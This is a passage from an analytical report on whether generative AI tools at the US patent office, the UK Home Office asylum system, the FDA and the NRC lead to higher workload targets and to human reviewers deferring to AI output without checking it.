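The USPTO says in its slides that the cut aligns credit with workload, and that examiners allow about twice as large a share of these applications at the first action. This makes sense if the foreign examination makes the case easier. But examiners who accepted the foreign findings without checking them would also allow more applications and finish sooner, and the office would then mistake their deference for a light workload. An examiner can still repeat the whole search, but she gets about three and a half fewer hours of credit than on an ordinary case.

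The office could treat AI search results the same way, since it already has the accounting method. It doesn't seem to have done so yet, and the slides show no cut in credit for running an AI search. A foreign examiner's finding deserves more weight than a ranked list of documents, because the foreign examiner has compared the prior art with the claims and reached a decision.

The office also cut the credit for interviews, in which an examiner and an applicant discuss the claims, often to clear up a misunderstanding about the invention. Examiners had received an hour's credit for each interview. From October 2025 they got one hour for each new application and another if the applicant paid to continue after a final rejection, with more only if a supervisor agreed. *Patent Examiners Again Receive Credit For Extra Interviews* (Kass, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the office had reversed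 this policy. So the office does sometimes give examiners time back, at least when applicants also want it to.

### More review of quality, some of it short-lived

In its 2026 appraisal plan, the office raised the weight of production in an examiner's rating from 30 to 40 percent. It raised the weight of quality by the same amount, so it would be unfair to describe the plan as purely a push for output. To offset these increases, the office cut the weight of docket management from 30 percent to 10.

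Supervisors must also now carry out at least four in-depth reviews of each examiner's work every quarter, up from two. They already reviewed everything that junior examiners wrote. The new requirement was a shorter review of every first action that a senior examiner wrote, before it went out. This review covered the independent claims (those that stand on their own) and any dependent claims the examiner meant to allow. JD Supra's account, in which supervisors check every office action, is therefore a little too broad.

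Under the checking rule from the theory section, an examiner has more reason to check an AI output when someone is more likely to catch an error she missed. The extra reviews should therefore have encouraged checking, though probably less than their number implies. A supervisor who reads a first action can spot a weak argument or a misread reference, but would have to repeat part of the search to notice that the examiner overlooked an older patent.

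The scoring of errors also weakened the incentive, at least when GAO examined it in 2025. For examiners at GS-12 and above, the office calculated

error rate = reviews that found a clear error ÷ all office actions issued that year

The error rate is calculated over all of an examiner's actions, including those nobody reviewed. If an examiner issues 133 actions a year and her supervisor reviews eight, her error rate would be about 6 percent even if all eight contained a clear error. GAO confirms that examiners could pass on quality when all their reviewed work contained errors. Supervisors could also choose which actions to review and leave some of the errors they found out of the appraisal. If the office still uses this formula, doubling the reviews raises the highest possible error rate in this example to 12 percent, a modest improvement.

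The extra layer of review for senior examiners lasted about seven months. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Boss Scraps ‘Unacceptable’ Examination Initiative* (2026) reports that John Squires, the office's director, told supervisors in May 2026 that he was suspending it immediately in response to their feedback. The office was trying to improve morale, and a second review of every first action must have taken supervisors a lot of time. But GAO found in November that the office was still requiring more applications from each examiner. Senior examiners therefore had the same higher target with somewhat less scrutiny, just as the office was preparing to give them generative AI tools, which write text as well as find documents.

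### What examiners said about the time they had

GAO held its focus groups before the targets rose. Most of the groups described unfinished searches (see the first section), and the examiners' comments show that they feel the shortage of time most after the first office action. That action earns 1.25 of an application's two counts, so the office allows much less time for everything after it. Some applicants take advantage of this by filing very broad claims, waiting for the first rejection and then rewriting the claims so heavily that the examiner effectively has a new invention to search. One examiner said the four hours allowed for a final rejection weren't enough to examine a completely new set of claims.

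Patent office officials gave a more innocent explanation for the rewriting. They said applicants often don't know at first whether an invention will sell, so they spend little on the initial claims and more once they know. Both explanations may be true, and the examiner's problem is the same either way. Tools that map claims onto prior art would be especially tempting at this stage, because the examiner has very little time to compare them herself and even less to check the tool's comparison.

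In principle, an examiner can ask her supervisor for more time. One examiner called this "a cardinal sin" in their art unit, the small group of examiners who specialise in a technology, and another hadn't known it was possible. Participants in some of the groups said any extra time was usually too little, and one said it was typically an hour or two. Examiners would find it hard to rely on such requests for time to check AI outputs.

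In May 2025, after GAO published these findings, the office acknowledged that balancing quality, time and cost was a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025). The office raised its output targets in October 2025.

GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, published in November 2026, found that annual examiner attrition had more than doubled in five years. It was 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 and 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, and it was still 7.6 percent over the 12 months to August 2026. GAO concluded that at that rate the office is unlikely to reach its backlog goal before 2031, even with each examiner doing more work.

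The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that higher workloads and reduced training could keep attrition high and lower the quality of examination. These are predictions, and the union has an interest in lower targets. GAO's summary lists the wider use of AI search tools as one of the office's responses to the backlog, but it attributes the risks to the workload and the training cuts. It doesn't estimate how much time the tools save or link them to the higher targets.

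Attrition also affects how well the office can supervise AI. USPTO's *Barry J. Schindler*, a biography of the acting commissioner for patents, puts the number of examiners at about 9,500, so attrition of 7.6 percent means roughly 700 leave each year. Robertson's *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the office planned to hire about 900 examiners that fiscal year and 1,100 the next. Most of the first year's recruits would only replace people who had left. By the office's grade factors, two GS-7 examiners produce as much as one GS-15. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, less experienced pathologists relied more on the AI. If examiners resemble them, a workforce with more beginners and less training will be more likely to defer.

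### What examiners may use generative AI for

Reports about AI at the patent office can seem contradictory, partly because the office introduced different tools to different staff at different times. Similarity Search, a text-based tool, came first, in September 2022, according to OBWB. The office added DesignVision, an image search tool for design patents, in July 2025, and neither tool writes anything for the examiner.

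Scout, the office's internal generative AI tool, lets staff choose among language models from several companies. It began as a small project and had just over 200 users, according to an undated account by Crowell & Moring. In August 2025 the outgoing chief information officer, Jamie Holcombe, announced a plan to release it to the whole office that October. He suggested that new examiners could ask it about procedure instead of bothering their supervisors, MeriTalk reported.

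The release took longer for patent examiners than for trademark staff. Mondaq reports that at the end of April 2026 the office was still testing its generative AI with supervisors, and ordinary examiners couldn't use it for official examination work. Every trademark unit, including the attorneys who examine applications, had Scout by 1 July, according to USPTO's *Head of the class*.

Patent examiners' summary tool had been available for only a few months when Deborah Stephens, by then the chief information officer, said on 23 September that it had produced over 100,000 summaries, according to MeriTalk's *AI is a ‘Supportive Assistant’ for Patent Examiners, Official Says*. This is a large number for an office that received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025. The total doesn't show how many summaries examiners read, or whether they went on to read the specification.

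According to OBWB, examiners can use Scout only for summarising, while its other functions, which include looking for unclear claims, making recommendations based on the examination manual and analysing software code, are limited to administrative staff. FedScoop treats the summary tool as separate from Scout, but the two sources agree on what examiners can do with it. The figure of 7,000 regular Scout users covers the whole office, not just patent examiners.

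The dated sources therefore suggest that, by September 2026, ordinary patent examiners could use generative AI to summarise applications but not to write office actions. They may also have been able to ask it about procedure, as Holcombe had planned, although OBWB's account suggests otherwise.

In October, the acting commissioner, Barry Schindler, predicted that AI agents could cut the whole review to a year. According to Graham, his reason was that examiners could "pick up the phone and have conversations", presumably with applicants. If so, part of the gain would come from examiners settling disputes by talking instead of exchanging documents for months, and they would spend some of the time saved on interviews. That plan would have fit poorly with the limit on interview credit, which the office dropped about six weeks later. One lawyer, in Legal 500's *The Patent Office Is About To Take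 Away Your Most Valuable Free* (2026), doubts that the office will reach one year across the board but thinks that even two years would change how companies file patents.

### Whether AI caused the targets to rise

The dates make it unlikely that time saved by generative AI caused the increase of October 2025.

| Date | Targets and review | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | | Similarity Search launches |
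| October 2025 | Targets rise; supervisors review more work | Automated search pilot begins |
| March–April 2026 | | Office announces new search and pre-examination tools; ordinary examiners still can't use generative AI |
| May 2026 | Office suspends the extra review of senior examiners | |
| By September 2026 | | Examiners have over 100,000 AI summaries |
| October 2026 | | Office describes plans for AI agents |
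| December 2026 | Office has restored credit for extra interviews | |

Time savings from generative AI could not have led the office to raise its targets, because ordinary examiners had no generative tool for official work when the targets went up. Similarity Search was introduced three years before the increase, but examiners said in the fiscal 2023 surveys that their AI tools made examination take longer. The office would have had to ignore its own survey results to conclude that the tools were saving time.

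The details of the increase don't look like a response to AI either. The office changed the rating bands for all examiners and the grade factor for GS-15 examiners, in every technology, and the slides report no change to expectancies. If the office had wanted to reclaim time saved by AI searches, the obvious method would have been to reduce expectancies, especially in technologies where a text search works well. To adjust for Similarity Search, for example, it might have cut the hours for software but not for fishing lures.

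The slides also give other reasons for the changes. They say the new GS-15 factor brings the grade back into line with its level of expertise, as it was before fiscal year 2020. They justify the 100 percent threshold by saying that "fully successful" should mean meeting the expectations of the job, and they refer to a government-wide memorandum on holding federal employees accountable. The text of the slides doesn't mention AI. The agency may have reasons it didn't put on the slides, but a return to an older standard and a government-wide policy are both plausible explanations.

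The office might have raised targets because it expected AI to save time soon, and this version of the claim is harder to dismiss. Holcombe had planned to release Scout to everyone in October 2025, the month the targets rose. The title of IPWatchdog's *Squires Emphasizes AI, Dubs Inherited Backlog ‘An Absolute Dumpster Fire’* (2025) suggests that Squires was also talking about AI and the backlog together that month. In March 2026 he told Congress that AI tools would become examiners' "superpowers" and help reduce the backlog, according to IANS's *AI to power patent system overhaul*. An official who believed this in October might have felt more comfortable asking examiners for more work.

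That would still not prove the full claim, because the backlog gave the office a strong reason to act with or without AI. Officials have publicly promised faster examination, but in the remarks reported here, none of them says that a particular target is fair because a tool saves a particular number of hours. In March 2026 IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts* (2026) summarised the then acting commissioner's priorities as better quality, shorter waits and tools that help examiners work more efficiently, but it did not describe a way of setting targets.

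AI also explains little of the progress so far. On 6 April 2026 the backlog stood at 776,995, and USPTO announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it was issuing more first actions than it received applications. About three-quarters of the fall between January 2025 and August 2026 had happened by that date. The newer search tools had barely begun to reach examiners, and the summary tool probably hadn't launched. Squires mentioned both AI tools and hiring when he welcomed the milestone, but the extra work the office required of each examiner is a more likely cause than tools most of them didn't yet have.

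The fall in the backlog is also a poor measure of how much faster the office works. GAO found that applicants' average wait for a final decision rose by 11 percent over the same period. Part of this rise may come from examiners working through old cases, since finishing an application that has waited for years raises that month's average. But the backlog includes only applications still waiting for a first action, and examiners earn most of their counts for that action. An office could therefore cut its backlog by concentrating on first actions while applicants wait longer for the later steps.

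The ratchet can be properly tested once the office has estimated how much time its AI tools save. Officials said in April that the office would expand its generative tools only if there was evidence that they improved quality and saved time. This condition is sensible, but any tool that meets it will come with an estimate of the hours it saves. The office had no such estimate in October 2025, and it could subtract this one from the time it allows examiners. If it later cuts expectancies most in the technologies where a tool saves the most time, that will be good evidence that AI savings are raising targets. Another across-the-board increase in targets would be ambiguous, because the backlog could explain it just as well.

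### "The examiner leads"

The office has responded to worries about deference by saying that people remain in charge. Stephens said that "the examiner leads, and AI is a supportive assistant", and promised that the office wouldn't compromise on quality and would make sure a tool was sound before releasing it. In April, officials said that examiners would remain the authors of their decisions even when AI wrote the draft. These are worthwhile commitments, and the slow release to patent examiners suggests that officials take them fairly seriously. But making examiners responsible for their decisions doesn't ensure that they have time to compare an AI summary with the application.

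An examiner has more time per application than before October 2025 only if the AI tools save more time than the higher targets removed. In the 20-hour example, a GS-15 examiner at the lowest passing score lost 1.8 hours per application. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI summary saves her 1.5 hours of reading but takes half an hour to compare properly with the specification. She gains one hour but still has 0.8 hours less than before the change. If she skips the comparison, she has only 0.3 hours less.

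A GS-14 examiner lost only 0.8 hours, so the same tool would leave her slightly better off even if she checked every summary. A moderately good tool could make up for the increase at most grades, but not for the senior examiners who sign their own work. A tool that saved no time, or added some, would leave everyone worse off. The October 2025 slides list interviews, long reference lists and lengthy claims as examples of work that can earn extra hours. Checking AI output isn't among the examples, though ordinary examiners had no generative tools to check when the office wrote the slides.

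Examiners have given the office reason to doubt that its older tools save much time. In a survey from the second quarter of fiscal year 2024, 46 percent were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior art search tools. That figure covers all search tools, and many of the complaints in GAO's focus groups were about crashes and buttons that stopped working, not about AI. In the fiscal 2023 surveys, examiners were also eager to hear about the office's plans for AI, so they weren't simply hostile to it.

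The automated search pilot, which sends applicants up to ten documents, gives people outside the office a limited view of search quality. By mid-April 2026 the office had received only 169 petitions to join and had granted 76, although it had room for 3,200 applications. In comments collected in IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), one attorney complained that three of the ten documents in his case were barely relevant and the other seven were much worse. Another commenter claimed that examiners had repeatedly told managers that their AI search was ineffective. The first comment concerns a single application and the second is hearsay. OBWB also notes that it's unclear whether the pilot used Similarity Search.

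If the search results are this poor, examiners are less likely to rely on them too much, because an examiner who opens ten useless documents soon learns to ignore the list. Examiners still have to run the search, though, so a bad tool wastes their time. The danger of deference grows as the tools improve, which is also when the office will have the strongest case for cutting the time it allows examiners.

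OBWB offers the only hint in these sources that patent examiners may already be deferring too much to AI. The firm reports an apparent surge in rejections that combine five or more earlier documents to argue that an invention is obvious, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. It suggests that examiners may be assembling these rejections from Similarity Search's ranked list. Some of the rejections may be weak, because a skilled person would rarely have a reason to combine so many documents. But an examiner who has read every document may also have to cite many of them when the claims are long and detailed.

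The office could check this fairly easily, because its records contain every rejection and, for AI searches, the query and the documents it returned. If examiners are combining Similarity Search results without much thought, the number of documents per rejection should have risen after the office made the tool compulsory, and most of the additional documents should come from the top of its list. The rise should also be larger among GS-15 examiners, who lost the most time. Stephens said that her staff look at "adoption metrics and usage all the time". Those figures measure how often examiners use a tool, but not whether they check its results.

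## AI tools in agencies with backlogs and review deadlines

The American patent office raised its output targets before most of its AI tools arrived. At the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, the two changes happened at about the same time. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that every decision-making unit had an AI tool for searching policy documents by July 2025, and that managers raised caseworkers' productivity targets that same month. John Tuckett, the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration, doesn't connect the two events, but their timing makes the Home Office a good second place to look for a link between AI and rising targets. The FDA, which reviews new drugs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, work to decision dates rather than output targets.

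### Asylum targets and the time they leave

At the end of 2023, 97,787 asylum cases were waiting for an initial decision. The number fell by 40 percent by October 2025, and in November the Home Office met its goal of fewer than 50,000. Delay harms claimants, who wait without knowing whether they can stay, and the government pays to house many of them, some in hotels. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said that 60.6 percent of claims were getting an initial decision within six months by January 2026, the highest share since 2017. He also said that the department was investing in AI to speed up decisions.

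Tuckett's inspectors surveyed caseworkers in July and early August 2025, and 252 answered the questions about targets. Five percent thought their targets were at the right level, and 86 percent disagreed. About a quarter said they regularly met their targets. Asked about senior managers' priorities, 84 percent chose the quantity of caseworkers' output and 2 percent chose its quality. Unhappy caseworkers may have been more likely to reply. Senior managers told the inspectors that the targets were achievable and that some staff lacked the skills to meet them.

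The managers' concern about skills was reasonable, though the Home Office had caused much of the problem. In 2023 it quickly hired over 800 caseworkers without testing whether they could analyse evidence or write decisions. Caseworkers who left typically did so after about 11 months. Inexperience and hard targets together probably make deference to AI more likely, as at the patent office.

There is some direct evidence that caseworkers scrutinised claims less when they were short of time. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour slot for the interview in which claimants explain why they need protection. Inspectors found case files in which caseworkers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had failed to explore important facts. An internal assurance team had seen the same thing in autumn 2024, and the reason given was time pressure. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7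 percent of completed interviews needed another interview, compared with 2.1 percent in the 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the time limit, because the caseworkers had changed too. The Home Office also disputes that the limit is so strict. It says that since November 2024 caseworkers have been able to take two and a half hours, or three if necessary, and that interviews recently averaged two hours and one minute. The evidence supports the link between less time and less scrutiny, but it does not involve AI.

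The Home Office scores a sample of decisions for quality and wants at least 75 percent to be satisfactory, meaning they contain only minor errors. The share was 45 percent in the year to March 2024 and 51 percent in the year after that. In the year to October 2025 it was 54 percent by the inspectors' calculation and 62 percent by the department's. Only a few months of that last period came after the July 2025 changes, so these scores can't show what effect the higher targets or the search tool had.

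### What the asylum pilots measured

The Home Office tried two AI tools in 2024. The summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The policy-search tool is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in a claimant's country. The figures below come from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

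| | Summarisation tool | Policy-search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes of reviewing transcripts | 37 minutes of researching policy |
| Users who would carry on using it | 65% | 54% |
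| Users with doubts | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in its accuracy |

Caseworkers recorded their own cases, and they knew whether they had the tool. The Home Office chose units based on availability rather than how typical they were. It acknowledged these limits and recommended a full evaluation after any wider release. The figures in minutes are a reasonable first estimate, but they leave out an important drawback.

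Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before caseworkers saw it. They rejected 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without AI. The published saving is the difference in the time caseworkers spent on transcripts. It doesn't subtract the specialists' hours, so it is a gross saving in the theory section's terms. If a specialist needed 15 minutes to check a summary (an invented figure), the net saving would be 8 minutes instead of 23.

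The screening also weakens the pilot's reassuring result on quality. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups, found that a similar proportion passed, and blamed none of the failures on the tool. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would notice a faulty summary or repeat its mistake in a decision.

In interviews, the evaluators asked 11 caseworkers whether they had become too reliant on the summaries. None felt that the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because caseworkers wouldn't know about omissions they had missed. The Home Office could get better evidence by giving caseworkers some of the rejected summaries from closed cases, along with the transcripts, and counting how many faults they found.

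Some caseworkers do seem to have checked the summaries. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who wanted to verify a statement had to search dozens of pages for it. Some users said they saved very little time because the references were missing. The most careful users may therefore have saved the least time, and an average saving does not show the difference between them and people who simply trusted the summary.

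The policy-search tool's output is easier to check. The Home Office limited what the tool could do so that caseworkers would have to open the full policy note, and users said that it gave them enough information and references for 82 percent of queries. Caseworkers may still not read the note properly, but checking a reference takes less time than searching a transcript without one.

### Reading the summary or reading the transcript

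Caseworkers still have to read the interview. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that they must read all the evidence and case notes specific to a claimant before deciding. He added that routine quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted.

In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Sam Illingworth (2026) argues that this requirement doesn't fit with the claimed saving. The 23 minutes are time spent reviewing transcripts, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

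This argument is good but not conclusive. If 23 minutes was a 32 percent saving, the comparison group spent about 72 minutes on a transcript and the tool's users about 49. Forty-nine minutes is roughly a minute a page for a 50-page transcript, enough for a quick read of the whole thing. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the details faster. The Home Office also describes the summary partly as a way to refresh a caseworker's memory.

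Whether a summary is safe to use as a refresher depends on whether the reader conducted the interview. About 73 percent of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. An interviewer who decides the claim can compare the summary with what she remembers the claimant saying. But caseworkers leave at a rate of 42 percent a year, so some cases will pass to a colleague whose only independent check on the summary is the transcript.

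Both tools create new text for the caseworker to consider instead of merely sorting existing documents, a point stressed in a March 2026 legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law network. A list of pages to read may leave a page out, but a summary can also change the emphasis of an account even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

The quality checks that Norris cited probably don't reveal very often that an examiner skipped the transcript. Tuckett reports that the Home Office had cut its routine sample from 3.5 percent of decisions to 2 percent. A reviewer who looks at a decision can see whether it deals with the main points of the interview, but the examiner could have taken those points from a good summary.

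Claimants catch some errors by appealing, but those who win have no reason to appeal, even if the decision was careless. Appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to over 29,000 in 2023–24. But after the Home Office changed its casework system, it couldn't send appeal outcomes back to the units that had made the decisions, a problem it expected to fix by the end of 2025. In the meantime, a tribunal could overturn a decision without the caseworker ever finding out, so appeals gave caseworkers little personal reason to check for errors.

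### Faulty summaries in live use

On 20 April 2026, when an MP asked about error rates, Norris cited the pilot's rate of 9 percent and said the summarisation tool wasn't yet in operational use. It went into use a week later. Over the following months, specialists checked 203 live summaries. Illingworth, citing replies to freedom of information requests, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. His figures don't account for the other 19.

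The failure rate is uncertain. Specialists rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and failed 30 of them a second time. If all 56 came from the original 203, specialists confirmed about 15 percent as faulty. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 10 to 20 percent. That is still probably worse than the pilot's 9 percent, and in the pilot specialists removed the bad summaries before anyone used them.

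The marking rules make the result more worrying. A summary fails if the specialist judges it useless for getting to know the case or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. If a claimant describes two arrests and the summary accurately describes only the less serious one, the summary could pass. This kind of omission is also the hardest error for a busy caseworker to notice.

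Open Rights Group, a British digital rights group, complains in its October 2026 investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. The share itself matters less than it seems to, because a random sample of 203 estimates the error rate almost equally well whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000. The 0.3 percent also appears to be based on one summary for each of about 17,500 cases a month, since the Home Office hasn't published the actual number. But with so few summaries checked, almost every faulty one goes to a caseworker without a specialist seeing it first.

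The email inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. With thousands of summaries and a failure rate anywhere near 15 percent, hundreds must have contained faults. Some caseworkers may have missed them. Others may have spotted a fault and used the transcript instead without reporting it, because reporting takes time and doesn't count towards a target. We can't tell from seven reports which happened more often.

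Claimants are the most likely to notice that a summary is wrong, but they don't see it. Illingworth quotes Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirming that the department doesn't specifically tell claimants that it has used AI. Claimants can correct the interview record, but not the summary.

This evidence shows that the tool makes errors and that few people are in a position to catch them, but not that caseworkers accepted the errors. To find that out, the Home Office would have to check how many decisions in the 45 cases with failed summaries repeated the mistake. Such a study would be cheap and would measure overreliance far better than asking people whether they felt influenced.

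The Home Office defends the tools by saying that people make the decisions. A spokesperson said the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department also said it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. Tuckett's office, which is choosing next year's inspections, has asked Open Rights Group for more information but hasn't confirmed that it will examine the tools.

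Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. Suspension would remove the tools' errors, but if the pilot estimates are right, caseworkers who use both would need about an hour more per case. Unless managers also lowered the targets, caseworkers would have to make up that hour, perhaps by asking fewer questions in interviews or reading transcripts more quickly, which could reduce scrutiny.

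### Chatbots that caseworkers weren't allowed to use

The clearest misuse of AI in the asylum system involved different tools, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The Home Office had released Copilot to staff but barred them from using it for asylum interviews or decisions. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that some caseworkers had nevertheless used such tools inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

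In Tuckett's survey, 38 of 252 caseworkers (15 percent) said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions. The published results don't list these tools, so some of the caseworkers may have meant something harmless.

The inspectors' finding is the nearest thing to documented deference at the Home Office. A caseworker who broke the rules to get help with a decision letter probably wanted to save time, and she might have signed the result with little checking. But she might also have written the reasons herself and asked the chatbot to improve her English. The finding shows that some caseworkers used AI for prohibited work, but without the letters and prompts, it doesn't show that they accepted the AI's conclusions.

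It does suggest that a ban isn't enough to control how people use AI when they have hard targets and a chatbot on their computer. The official tools at least have an inbox and a sample of checked summaries, while nobody checks the output of a banned chatbot.

### Whether the search tool raised asylum targets

In April 2025, the Home Office published its estimate of 37 minutes saved per case. By July, the search tool was in every unit and targets had gone up. This fits better than anything at the patent office with the claim that agencies turn AI savings into higher targets, because Home Office managers had an estimate of the time saved before they raised the targets.

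But managers also had a deadline for reducing the backlog, as the Home Office originally wanted fewer than 50,000 waiting cases by September 2025, two months after the increase. Inspectors had criticised its "relentless" focus on productivity in 2021 and 2023, before either tool was used in live casework. Managers had pushed for more decisions for years and could have done so again without an AI tool.

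If they did count on the tool, they acted too early. Only 38 percent of the surveyed caseworkers had used it when the survey closed in August, so a target based on the full 37 minutes would have relied on a saving that most of them hadn't made. Even if those who used it had saved 37 minutes on every case, the average across all respondents would have been about 14 minutes. Of the 137 who gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used made them more productive, 40 percent agreed and 28 percent disagreed.

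According to Tuckett, a time-and-motion study later supported the increase. Such studies can make a target fairer by measuring how long the work takes. They can also cause the gradual loss of checking time described in the theory section, if they average the times of caseworkers who read the full policy note with those of caseworkers who relied on its AI summary. Tuckett doesn't say whether the study separated the two groups. If the Home Office published the timings, anyone could see whether they included checking.

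The summarisation tool is a cleaner test of whether AI savings push targets up, because it arrived nine months after the increase. If the Home Office raises targets again and cites the 23-minute saving, that will be strong evidence that they do. The saving would also be a bad basis for a target, because it comes from a pilot in which someone else did the checking.

### Drug review with more than a thousand vacancies

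The FDA's review deadlines are a harder constraint than a backlog goal. When the agency loses reviewers, it can't let the queue grow without breaking its commitment to drug companies, so the remaining reviewers have less time for each application. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, November 2026) reported that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before.

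During the same period, in June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, its internal AI assistant, after a pilot in scientific review, and the commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, ordered every FDA centre to adopt AI, according to Smith (2026), in *FDA Launches Elsa 4.0, Consolidates Data Systems Into New HALO Platform*. The version released in May 2026 can write documents, analyse data, draw charts and run custom agents. All staff can use it, including drug reviewers and factory inspectors.

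Officials said at a 2026 conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and applications, and that AI was dramatically reducing this burden. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), a law firm's account of the conference, doesn't describe any measurement behind the claim. The one precise figure it gives is 98 percent accuracy for removing confidential material from documents the agency must release. Redacting documents is a different job from reviewing a drug, and even in redaction, much depends on how serious the remaining 2 percent of errors are.

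The half-and-half estimate allows a rough calculation of how much time Elsa needs to save. If ten reviewers each have 100 hours, they spend 500 hours gathering information and 500 judging it. If two of them leave, 800 hours remain. To keep 500 hours for judgement, the team must do the gathering in 300, a cut of 40 percent. With a smaller cut, reviewers would have less time for judgement than before, even though the tool had saved time. These numbers are invented, apart from the even split, but the same calculation applies to any agency that loses staff while its deadlines stay the same.

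The FDA's answer to worries about checking is that experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" (FDA, 2026). This is a statement of policy, and the announcement of the new version of Elsa in which it appears gives no figures on how often reviewers correct the tool or how long they spend checking it.

The same release makes part of that promise harder to keep. Staff used to upload documents to Elsa themselves, so they knew what it was working from. The agency is now connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data. This should save a lot of tedious work and may turn up documents a reviewer wouldn't have found. But a reviewer who didn't choose the documents has to find out which ones Elsa used before she can tell whether it missed something.

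Skadden advises companies to look for AI-generated reasoning in what the FDA sends them. Companies will probably be good at this when the agency refuses a drug or asks for another trial, because they know the data and have a lot of money at stake. They have much less reason to point out a mistake in their favour. Company checks are therefore better at catching wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals, and patients bear most of the harm from a wrongful approval.

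The FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, has defended the tools as a way to get treatments to patients faster. This is a serious argument, since delay also harms patients. If reviewers do spend half their time collecting documents, it makes sense to use software for that work. The concern is how the FDA will use the time saved.

The agency's advertisements for over 1,000 jobs suggest that it hasn't decided to let Elsa do the work of the people who left. Its plans may change. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the AI strategy uncertain.

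### Reactor licences in 18 months

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to decide applications to build and run new reactors and 12 months to decide applications to keep existing ones running. The order also required the agency to completely rewrite its regulations within 18 months, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). Some of the experts who review reactors presumably had to help with the rewrite.

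The order argued against delay, noting that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 but that only two new ones had entered commercial operation since then. A safe reactor generates no electricity while it waits for its licence. The NRC has already done some work faster, including renewing the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its quickest renewal of that kind.

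AI probably had little to do with the NRC's review deadlines. The agency's internal chatbot, SimplifAI, which answers questions using NRC documents, launched in August 2025, three months after the order. Most of the agency's other uses of AI were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The deadlines came first, so time saved by AI can't have caused them, and if anything they gave the NRC a reason to want AI.

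Applicants have seen the most striking time saving so far. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced that an AI system had turned a safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page draft licence application in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Smith (2026) reported in *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* that the system also identified information that a full application would still need.

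This demonstration used a single document, was run by a department that wants more reactors, and compared the system with a typical timeline, not with a team doing the same job. It also measured drafting, not review. If the system finds gaps before an applicant files, NRC reviewers will waste less time on incomplete applications. But easier drafting could also bring in more applications, and the executive order calls for a high-volume process for small reactors. Someone at the NRC would still have to read each application, and could no longer assume that an engineer had thought about every page.

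Fewer people are left to do that reading. The NRC has been losing staff faster than normal, and the White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. He expected interns and fellows to replace them.

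In September 2026 the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said that success with AI would mean inspectors spending less time on administration, reviewers finding information faster and newer employees drawing on decades of institutional knowledge, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. She added that the agency must achieve this without compromising the quality or independence of its decisions. These are sensible aims, but a newer employee who asks a chatbot what her predecessors knew is badly placed to notice a wrong answer, and the veterans who could notice it are leaving.

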